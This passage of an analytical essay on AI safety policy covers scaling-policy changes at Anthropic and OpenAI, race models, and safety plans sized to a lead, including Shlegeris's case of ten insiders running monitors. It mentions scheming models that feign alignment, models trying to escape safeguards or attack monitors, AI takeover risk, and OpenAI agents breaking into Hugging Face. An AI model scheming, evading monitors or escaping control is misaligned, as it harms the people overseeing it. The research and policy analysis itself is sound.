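OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's is weaker than it sounds, because if the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still keep the promise. The requirement not to increase overall risk matters more, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met it.

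### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic said it changed its policy in response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It had also hoped that its original policy would become a voluntary standard or shape new laws, but said in the announcement quoted by The Indian Express that only some of these hopes had been fulfilled.

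The strength of this argument depends on the danger. If a rival already sells an unguarded model, a second developer's classifiers do little to stop someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person can use the rival's model. The argument is much weaker for models that might cause a catastrophe on their own. Suppose five developers each run an independent 2% risk of this. If one of them stops, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 9.6% to 7.8%. That drop of 1.8 percentage points is nearly all the risk the developer was adding, even though the other four continue.

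Each developer can also use its rivals as an excuse to proceed. Anthropic has adopted some checks against this. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that rivals pose anyway, it must publish its analysis of the competition and explain how it affected the decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this justification plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body with a formal role in overseeing the company) must explicitly approve the risk report. These steps would make such a decision more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

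Many critics objected mainly to the broken promise. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance centre GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on others, it could have said so from the start, and called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

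The insider is right that Anthropic had always allowed for revision. But having to justify lowering safeguards is different from having to delay only after finding evidence about competitors. The change also makes it harder for developers to rely on one another. In an earlier post on the new policy, Mowshowitz reported that some observers now considered such commitments worthless, and he asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep.

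### Whether the clause applied in November 2026

Anthropic may already have reached the level of capability at which its promises to delay can apply. On 10 November it told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not seem to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Both statements can be true, and a company that expects to cross the threshold soon could count as about to develop a highly capable model.

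Months earlier, the outside reviewer METR had agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But it thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a 1.97-fold speed-up in AI progress, against a threshold of 2. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

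Even so, Anthropic probably had no duty to delay. It would have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a highly capable model, which is hard to imagine when OpenAI's models were about as good as its own. It also probably lacked strong evidence that every such competitor could show that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic told investors that it was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

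The promise to delay thus applies when Anthropic is well ahead, which is also when a delay would hurt it least, and barely constrains the company in a close race.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explains why developers in a close race take fewer precautions. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

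One more number, e, describes the enmity between the teams. A team values winning safely at 1, the other team winning safely at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as there is no disaster, and if e is 1, it considers the other team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth about s − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival has no reason to overtake if

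s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ / e, or 1 if Δ / e is greater than 1. This is the safest outcome in which neither team wants to change its choice. There are also less safe outcomes of this kind, in which the rival takes so few precautions that it would regret winning, but the leader still has to limit its own precautions to avoid losing.

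With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would raise the leader's safety to 0.8. The calculation uses the rival's enmity because the rival decides whether to overtake. A leader that would be happy to see its rival win safely therefore still has to hurry if the rival doesn't feel the same way about the leader.

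Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows the same logic. But the model's prediction for teams without a lead is too extreme. In the model, two evenly matched teams choose no safety at all and are certain to cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI paused its training in 2026 with little or no lead. The model assumes a single race with one winner and leaves out the harm that smaller accidents do to a company.

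Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, better information about capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows exactly how far ahead it is can judge how much safety to give up. This is a problem for Anthropic's policy because the company needs to know about its rivals' capabilities before its promise to delay takes effect.

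An agreement to choose full safety would help both teams in the example. The leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the rival's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the rival would be tempted to cheat, because it could win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, and that win would be worth more to it than 0.5. A promise to be as careful as one's competitors works only if each company can check what the others are doing, which is why Anthropic asks for strong evidence in its policy.

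### Adding a price for safety

In the original model, a unit of safety always takes away one unit of capability. To study cheaper safety techniques, one can add a price k, which is not in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. The team with the highest x − ks now wins. The rival has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ/k to overtake, so the leader's safety becomes

s = Δ / (k × e), up to a maximum of 1

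With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k, the capability given up per unit of safety, from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Doubling the lead would have the same effect, but a researcher outside the companies can usually do more to lower k. At a k of 0.4 the leader reaches full safety, and lowering k further only saves it capability.

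The result changes if only one team has the cheaper technique. Let k₁ be the leader's cost and k₂ the rival's. The same reasoning gives a safety level of Δ / (k₁ − (1 − e)k₂), capped at 1. The level is also 1 if the denominator is zero or negative.

| Who pays half price | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 0.40 | 60% |
| Both teams | 0.80 | 20% |
| Only the leader | 1.00 | 0% |
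| Only the rival | 0.27 | 73% |

If only the rival that is behind has the technique, it gives up less speed for its own safety and is more willing to try to overtake the leader. The leader then has to move faster and becomes less safe. As a result, the technique can increase the danger.

A company that comes second still has a powerful model, and everyone is better off if that model is safe. The table counts only the winner's AI, which is why it also suggests that a leader should keep a low-cost safety technique to itself. Amodei expects other companies to adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Researchers who publish a technique also don't need to know who is ahead, because the leader is never less safe than before when both teams get the same reduction in cost.

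A lower price also makes an agreement easier to keep. At the original price, the rival could gain about 0.3 by cheating on an agreement to choose full safety. At half price, it would have to reduce its safety to just under 0.6 to win, so it would gain only about 0.1. At a price of 0.4 or less, it would gain nothing. So companies that can't fully check one another's safeguards could still have some confidence in an agreement to use cheap ones.

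### When developers spend the savings on speed

In this extended model, when each unit of safety requires half as much capability, the leader still gives up 0.4 units of capability, so it gets twice as much safety and goes no faster. This happens because the teams can choose only their level of safety, and because a more capable AI is no more dangerous than a less capable one. A real developer could use part of the gain to build a more capable model or release it sooner.

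In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which largely cancelled the benefit. Economists call this risk compensation. Many later studies found little or no effect, though it is hard to measure because drivers may take years to adjust.

The case of a developer without rivals can illustrate how strong the effect might be. Suppose the developer values a world without its AI at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. If it builds an AI of capability c and avoids catastrophe, the world is worth 1 + c. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−c/S), where S measures how good the available safety techniques are. Expected value is highest at c = S − 1, or at c = 0 if S is less than 1. The table compares a developer that can raise capability without limit with one that can reach at most 3.

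| Safety techniques (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

At first, better safety techniques make a catastrophe more likely, because they lead the developer to build something it would otherwise have avoided. Aeroplanes went through a similar stage. If planes still crashed as often as the first prototypes did, very few people would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once the developer reaches the limit of what it can build, it can't use further improvements in safety techniques to build something more capable, so those improvements reduce the risk.

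These numbers depend heavily on the formula, which makes the compensation unusually strong. The developer acts consistently with its own values when it accepts more risk in return for a more useful AI, but people who share the risk without sharing the benefits would have good reason to object. The result is worse if the developer overestimates its safeguards, so honest testing of a cheap safeguard is almost as important as the safeguard itself. If S is 2 but the developer believes it is 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 22%.

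Compensation can happen only if safety concerns are holding a developer back. A company that is already building the most capable models its money and chips allow can't go much faster when a safeguard becomes cheaper. Developers were probably close to that limit for most of the industry's history. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's delay suggest that safety concerns now limit developers at least occasionally, so compensation deserves more attention than it did a few years ago.

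In the safety-performance trade-off model by Robert Trager and co-authors, rival firms divide their effort between safety and performance, and higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe. A new safety technique makes a system of given performance safer, but it also makes higher performance more attractive to each firm. When one firm speeds up, the others may have to follow, so the total effect can be larger than it would be for one developer alone.

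Whether a safeguard reduces risk depends roughly on whether the developer would have gone ahead without it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without the safeguard and a 4% chance with it. If the developer would have gone ahead anyway, the safeguard reduces the risk by 6 percentage points. If it would have held the model back, the safeguard increases the risk from zero to 4%, because the developer now proceeds. When it is unclear what the developer would have done, the safeguard reduces the expected risk if the chance that it would have gone ahead anyway is above 40% (4% divided by 10%).

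Anthropic's classifiers made Claude Opus 4 safer, but they also let the company release the model before finishing its assessment. If Anthropic had waited, some customers would have used other companies' models, which might have had weaker protections. Holding a model back reduces total risk by less than it appears to when customers switch to a less careful developer's model.

A developer whose safety rules let it go ahead whenever its rivals do has less need of a cheap safeguard to justify a launch, so it is more likely that it would have launched without one. If it had promised to pause unless it had adequate safeguards, it might use a cheap one to justify a launch it would otherwise have cancelled. A cheaper safeguard is therefore more likely to reduce risk when the developer's promise to stop is weaker.

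## Plans that set safety work by the length of the lead

A developer willing to slow down still has to decide how to use the time. A ten-year lead would allow research that nobody could finish in three months, so some safety researchers have written separate plans for long and short leads. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five. They are written mainly for different levels of political will, meaning how much companies and governments are willing to give up to stop misaligned AI (AI with aims its developers did not intend) from taking power.

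| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What the time allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Very large investment in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and perhaps makeshift handoff to AI |
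| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Reducing risk with a little computing power, getting research out of the models and preparing a handoff that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Trying to increase political will |

In a handoff, people let AI systems run safety research and make strategic decisions with little human involvement. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are his personal judgements, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. The difference reflects more than the extra time, because governments that could agree on a ten-year slowdown would probably also take many precautions that an indifferent company would skip.

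Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. The value of working on a plan depends on how likely the plan is as well as how risky it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 10% chance of happening and Plan D a 40% chance. Eliminating Plan A's 7% risk would lower the total risk by 0.7 percentage points, while lowering Plan D's risk by 5 points would lower the total by 2.

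Changing which plan happens could reduce the risk even more. On Greenblatt's figures, making Plan A 5 percentage points more likely and Plan E 5 points less likely would lower the total risk by 3.4 points. An international agreement may be much harder to reach than a better safeguard, but the calculation shows why some people think it is worth trying.

### A slowdown that governments agree on

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt co-wrote it, so his work on plans for short leads doesn't mean he prefers them. The group called the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction, though it thought the outcome plausible enough to aim for.

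In the scenario, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. Rodriguez and Cox, who introduced a podcast about it, wrote that the extra decade goes into solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Even with this slowdown, economic growth would roughly double every year.

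Under such a deal, a developer could use a safeguard that takes five months to install even if its nearest rival were only three months behind, because the rival would have to wait too. But the deal would be less likely to last if the safeguards were burdensome, because each side would have more to gain by secretly skipping them, as in the race between two teams.

### Using a lead of 1 to 12 months

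Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, also wrote an alignment roadmap for a company with much less time. They assumed that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. Its leaders would slow down for several months to prevent a takeover, but would be inclined to go ahead even at considerable risk. Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart would put Anthropic towards the lower end of this range.

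Greenblatt and Larsen called the roadmap a very rough draft. They thought a takeover by misaligned AI was arguably the most likely result even if a company followed the roadmap. They aimed to make good use of a short lead and did not claim that a short lead was enough.

The company first prepares safety methods while its models are still too weak to pose major existential risks. This phase lasts until AI makes labour in AI research about three times as productive. The company then uses its models for safety research, while guarding against scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned but works against its developers. It keeps improving the models until they could take over both AI research and safety research if people could trust them. It then pauses, tries to make them trustworthy, and hands the research over to them.

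The pause takes most of the lead but not all of it, because the AI systems will also need time to develop their successors safely once they are in charge. If a rival had already caught up, the systems would not have that time.

Greenblatt and Larsen would not pause earlier because better models can do more safety work per month and researchers can study more powerful systems. In one estimate, Greenblatt raised the speed-up in AI research to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up in safety research. If AI research goes 3 times as fast, safety research goes 1.9 times as fast, and if AI research goes 15 times as fast, safety research goes about 5 times as fast. A five-month pause would therefore produce nearly 10 months' worth of today's safety work at the earlier point and about 25 months' worth at the later one.

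That comparison assumes the company can pause for five months at either point. If its rivals also have better AI by the time of the later pause, they will catch up sooner. On these figures, the later pause produces more safety work only if it lasts at least 1.9 months. If a company waits for better models and its lead shrinks from five months to one, it would have done better to pause earlier, unless work on the later models is much more useful.

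The roadmap allows for pausing earlier in some cases. A company with a large lead can stop sooner and still have time to stop again later. It may also have to pause early if it can no longer supervise its models, or if supervising them takes too many resources for the work they do. US companies could slow down early and lose almost none of their lead if they did it together and Chinese developers were advancing mainly by using stolen models and methods, because the Chinese developers would then slow down too.

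A short lead also rules out some projects. One alternative to a handoff is whole brain emulation, which would run copies of human minds on computers so that people could keep up with AI. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this might take 3 to 5 years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, so a company with a six-month lead would waste its time by starting. Emulation would be very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

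Much of the safety research in the roadmap depends on repeatedly testing and improving a method. If each round takes too long, the company would have to rely on methods that it has strong theoretical reasons to trust. Research before the pause could provide some of these methods. Researchers could also build the tests before the pause so that the company could fit more rounds into it.

### Whether rivals would adopt the solution

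Even if the leading company makes its own AI systems safe, it still has to stop less careful competitors from building dangerous ones. If the alignment tax is low, the leader can give its solution away and competitors will probably use it. If the tax is high, competitors in a hurry will ignore the solution, so the leader must stay ahead of them, persuade governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. The tax will also slow the leader down, which makes it harder to stay ahead.

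A leader with nine months to spare can adopt a safety technique even if the same delay would put its rivals too far behind for them to adopt it. Research that shortens the delay is therefore still useful after the leader has adopted the technique, because it can help the technique spread to rivals.

The roadmap also considers a company that stops improving its models, lets others overtake it and puts everything into safety research for whichever company ends up ahead. Because the company would give up so much, stopping would be a convincing signal to governments that the danger was serious. Greenblatt and Larsen thought that chief executives were very unlikely to accept this and that rivals might fail to use the research properly. They also warned that a company could too easily use the worry about rivals as an excuse to keep racing.

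### Ten employees in an unwilling company

The ten worried employees in Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* are in a situation close to Plan D. Their company says it cares about AI risk but does little about it, and it might refuse to use any of its lead for safety work, even if the lead is long.

Shlegeris contrasted this with the standard of a very cautious developer, which might want less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a system tried fairly hard to get around the safeguards. He didn't expect companies to hold themselves to this standard. He thought too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead. Even without one, he thought ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

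The ten employees have little political capital, and they keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to let them carry on than to fire them. Their work can be complicated as long as it doesn't complicate the work of people outside the team. They could run an elaborate monitor themselves, for example, but could not ask a thousand engineers to fill in a form before each experiment.

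Shlegeris guessed that the ten might have 3% of the company's computing power, although ten people in a company with about 1,000 researchers make up only 1% of the research staff. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use the higher figure argued that some safety projects, such as monitoring internal use or training a model to make forecasts, would look reasonable to the company for other reasons, so the ten could get a larger share of the computing power than their share of the staff.

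Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind started from the same 1% and lowered it to 0.3%, arguing that safety researchers generally use less computing power than capabilities researchers and that this company would consider their work less useful than everyone else's. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team in 2023, which was 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The commenter said OpenAI had broken that promise, and doubted that a company less interested in the problem would be more generous.

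Published figures from OpenAI and Anthropic give an idea of how much monitoring these shares would cover. OpenAI's monitors add about 20% to the computing used by the work they monitor, while Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifiers add about 1%. The table assumes that the ten use their whole share for monitoring.

| Share of the company's computing | Share of its work they could monitor at 20% overhead | Share at 1% overhead |
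|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | All |
| 1% | 5% | All |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 30% |

Monitors like OpenAI's would leave most of the company's work unmonitored, even under the generous estimate. If monitoring added 1% overhead, the disagreement over 3% or 1% would hardly matter. Anthropic's classifiers detect a different danger, so nobody can yet promise the ten a monitor for a model's own misbehaviour with such low overhead, but the comparison shows how much they would gain from one.

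Shah objected mainly to the disruption to other people's work. He thought Shlegeris was greatly underestimating how complicated companies and their software are. Just finding out how a system works means bothering the people who run it. He thought monitoring after the fact would be easier, especially if the ten combined it with analysis that the company wanted anyway.

One reply was that Google's production systems are unusually complicated, and that the ten would work mostly with models used inside the company. Shah accepted that his experience at Google might mislead him. But he was willing to bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree than disagree that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of over 1,000 people, unless the organisation actively works to prevent this.

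OpenAI's repairs in 2026 support Shah's view because they required stopping other people's work, which ten employees without management's backing could not have done. Such a group might have persuaded the company to extend its existing monitors to a few more workloads.

Other commenters thought the company might not let the ten safety researchers carry out even measures that demand little of it. It could keep them away from risky projects, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or have AI do most of the research under a small trusted group that excludes them. Some also doubted that ten ordinary safety researchers would have the political skill the job requires, and Shlegeris's side agreed that at least some of the ten would need an unusual amount of it.

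The case also bears on whether worried employees should resign. Shlegeris said he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff. He made an exception for Anthropic, where he thought so many people would try to install reasonable safeguards that one more person would add much less. A commenter replied that people who had left knew better than outsiders whether they could have any effect, and that their leaving was evidence that they couldn't.

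### Research that outsiders can hand over

During the dangerous period, many more people who worry about AI risk will work outside the company than inside it. Shlegeris therefore proposed that outsiders develop techniques that the ten people inside could adopt. An academic or an employee of another company might spend a year on a monitor that the ten could not have built alongside their other work.

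What outsiders should prepare depends on who else is in the race. If an irresponsible company has a clear lead, Shlegeris thought responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research for the leader over making their own models safer. This agrees with the race model, in which a less burdensome technique does the most good when the leader has it. If several irresponsible companies are about level, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave work that benefits everyone, such as using AI to improve public defences, to people at other companies.

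One commenter noted that a company can't easily tell when a rival is far ahead, because rivals keep their best results secret. The commenter suggested that companies find ways to prove a lead without revealing anything that would help others catch up, perhaps combined with enforceable promises to give way to the leader.

Outside research can save the ten most of the development time but not all of the integration time. If the company keeps its internal systems secret, outsiders can't test a monitor on the software it would watch. The most useful things outsiders can provide are probably techniques with few connections to the rest of the company's systems, along with test results and data that the ten can use to adapt them. Outsiders can do more when a company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research found unmonitored routes in OpenAI's systems in 2026, but only because OpenAI had agreed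 to a review.

Outside help may be even more important for gathering evidence of danger. An irresponsible company could stop its own staff from publishing alarming results, or from doing the experiments at all. But its leaders might dismiss results from elsewhere. A commenter who raised both problems did not know how to reconcile them.

Another commenter suggested looking for safety measures that improve the main product, for example by catching failures such as jailbreaks. Ten employees would have a much easier time with these, since other teams would want them. RLHF shows that such a technique can spread widely, but also that a company may adopt only the useful part.

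### Better techniques or a larger safety budget

The safety-usefulness trade-off model, which Shlegeris set out for Redwood Research in 2026, also applies to such choices. In this model, a developer picks the safeguards that reduce risk most relative to the usefulness lost, until it has used up its safety budget. The loss can be measured in speed, so that a 20% loss slows the developer as much as if all its staff and computers worked 20% more slowly.

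In this invented example, a developer will give up 10% of its speed:

| Safeguard | Speed lost | Reduction in takeover risk | Reduction per 1% of speed | Easy for outsiders to check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking AI-written code before it runs | 6% | 3.0 points | 0.5 | No |
| Keeping models away from training systems | 4% | 1.6 points | 0.4 | No |
| Longer testing by outside evaluators | 3% | 0.3 points | 0.1 | Yes |

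The developer adopts the code checks and keeps its models away from the training systems. Together these use up the 10% of speed it is willing to give up, and they reduce risk by 4.6 points. If somebody persuades it to give up 13%, it can add the longer testing and reduce risk by 4.9 points. If researchers instead halve the slowdown from the code checks, it can adopt all three measures and still give up no more than 10%.

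Shlegeris thought the model worked in two situations. In one, a well-meaning developer in a hurry shares the safety researcher's values and beliefs, so it chooses the safeguards the researcher would have chosen.

In the other situation, the developer cares less about takeover risk, but people who do care can bargain with it. The clearest example is a group of valuable employees who might quit. If the company will give up 10% to keep them, and they choose how to spend it, they will also pick the safeguards that reduce risk most within that 10%. They know the company well enough to ask for the right things and to notice if it doesn't do them. Shlegeris suggested that getting more valuable employees to bargain this way would increase the safety budget.

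Evidence can also make a developer more willing to do safety work. If a developer shares the researcher's values but thinks misalignment is unlikely, a convincing experiment may change its mind, and it will be glad to know. But Shlegeris expected the evidence to be confusing enough that companies could partly discredit it.

An uncomfortable implication of the model is that capability research would let a reasonable developer devote more resources to safety, because a developer that is better at building AI loses less by giving up some of its progress. Shlegeris thought this effect was weaker than it looks, since advances spread to rivals through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. A developer whose rival gets the same advance a few months later gains very little extra room for safety work.

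### When someone else chooses the safeguard

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs. Suppose the regulators in the example care mainly about being able to verify what the company does, so they demand the longer testing. A company that only wants to satisfy them will do only that testing, which reduces risk by 0.3 points. Making the code checks cheaper won't change this, because nobody is asking for them.

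If the company also cares about the risk itself, the amount each technique slows it down still matters. After the testing, it can give up another 7% of its speed, which is enough for the code checks but not for the remaining safeguard as well, so risk falls by 3.3 points. If the checks slowed it half as much, it could use all three again. The benefit of making a technique less of a slowdown therefore depends on whether anyone with influence over the company wants the technique used.

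Shlegeris described several ways this can go wrong. Employees may be angry about something unimportant, and the company will then look for the easiest way to calm them. Outside risk assessors have to make arguments that their audience finds reasonable, so they concentrate on what they can justify. Legislators have to choose safeguards in advance, and companies will lobby to change the wording.

A law could in principle avoid the problem by limiting the total risk and letting companies find the cheapest way to meet the limit. Shlegeris didn't expect this to work. He thought companies would impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which compounds to about 27% or 49% over three years. Governments that believed such figures would do something much more drastic than set a limit. If a company reported that its risk was safely below the limit, he would almost certainly conclude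 that its assessment was wrong.

A dispute from November 2026 shows how hard it is to check such assessments. Google DeepMind had concluded in its safety reports that two Gemini 4 models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm through loss of control. Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research argued that the reports didn't demonstrate this. A regulator without technical staff would have trouble deciding who was right, and might reasonably prefer a rule it could check more easily.

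A limit on computing power looks like such a rule. The day after that criticism appeared, Westover and Nathan Sheffield proposed slowing AI progress by restricting, perhaps by law, how much computing power companies use to improve capabilities. A company's total computing power is fairly easy to measure, but they had to work out which activities count as improving capabilities. The same question applies to Anthropic's 14-day waits.

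Shlegeris concluded that people who want to influence companies should often judge a safeguard by how hard it would be to get companies to adopt it. That depends partly on the safeguard's price, how easily outsiders can check it, and which groups happen to like it. Protecting models from theft, for example, is relatively easy to ask for because companies have their own reasons to want it. But a very popular safeguard can be nearly useless, and a company that adopts one gets credit for safety without becoming much safer.

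This affects which techniques researchers should develop. A technique that works only when a company sincerely tries to make it work is a poor choice for a company under pressure. Shlegeris preferred techniques that outsiders can test thoroughly even when the company would rather do the minimum. Such techniques may be more expensive, since the company has to produce evidence as well as run the safeguard.

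He also thought taking the company's point of view had been a useful discipline, because staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. But he worried it had biased him towards asking what people with little influence could do, and away from asking how to cause major changes.

A different problem, raised by a commenter on his essay, is that monitors and other safeguards are themselves software that a model can attack, so better hacking skills could undo many of the gains from techniques that take few resources. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after he published the essay, and the attack made this concern considerably more serious.

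### Critics who think no technique is good enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no known technique would make superintelligent AI safe, however much a developer spent on it, so making safety cheaper would not solve the main problem. Developers can train a model to behave well in tests, but they don't know how to give it particular aims reliably. A method that works on models too weak to take over could fail on the first model strong enough to do so, and nobody would get a second attempt.

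On this view, a long lead helps little unless people use it to find something that works. A handoff is especially dangerous, because an AI able to do the hard parts of alignment research may already be too powerful to trust with it. Greenblatt and Larsen expected that people could still supervise models capable enough to take over safety research, but they weren't sure. Much of the disagreement about Plan C depends on whether they are right. A pause of a few months could achieve a great deal if models become useful for the hardest research before they become too dangerous to supervise. If the danger comes first, the company would use its lead on research it couldn't trust.

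The critics worry about models powerful enough to take over. None of the 2026 experiments on automated research used such a model, so they don't settle the question.

The critics' view also makes a cheap but weak safeguard look much worse. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and a free safeguard lowers this to 88%. The safeguard passes any test of price and installation time. But by the calculation used earlier for a safeguard that lowers risk from 10% to 4%, this one reduces expected risk only if the developer was at least 98% likely to proceed without it.

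People who share the critics' pessimism generally want to stop the development of superintelligence. One group of researchers has drafted an international agreement to do this until somebody can develop it safely. They think racing to build superintelligence is riskier than the agreement, but they accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and the US technological lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Checking compliance could also leak sensitive information.

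This proposal needs far more political will than any of the easily adopted techniques do, and its supporters can't be sure of getting it. But an inadequate technique is still inadequate when a developer is unwilling to do more. The ten employees could install every safeguard on their list and barely change the outcome if the critics are right, but if the critics are too pessimistic, the same safeguards could prevent a catastrophe at a company that would never have agreed to stop. If the company is certain to go ahead, the techniques are worth developing in both cases, provided that nobody presents them as proof that it is safe to do so.

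Shlegeris came to share part of the objection after his 2023 talk about Magma. In the preface to the transcript, *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, he explained why a 10–20% chance of AI takeover had not alarmed him more. The figure felt low to him because his own estimate used to be much higher and he spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates were higher still. He also saw his job as making the best of whatever situation developers were in, and left it to others to keep them out of such situations.

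He still thought companies would likely do something even riskier than the plan, and that it was worth trying to get them to at least follow it. But he had become more hopeful that they could be made to take much greater care, and thought it plausible that people should aim for a total risk of about 1% through coordination. To reach that level, developers would need to go much more slowly, or have much stronger arguments that their models were safe than the tests he had described could provide. He wrote that a developer in Magma's position should almost always put a lot of its effort into finding an alternative to deploying a dangerous model with only those safeguards.
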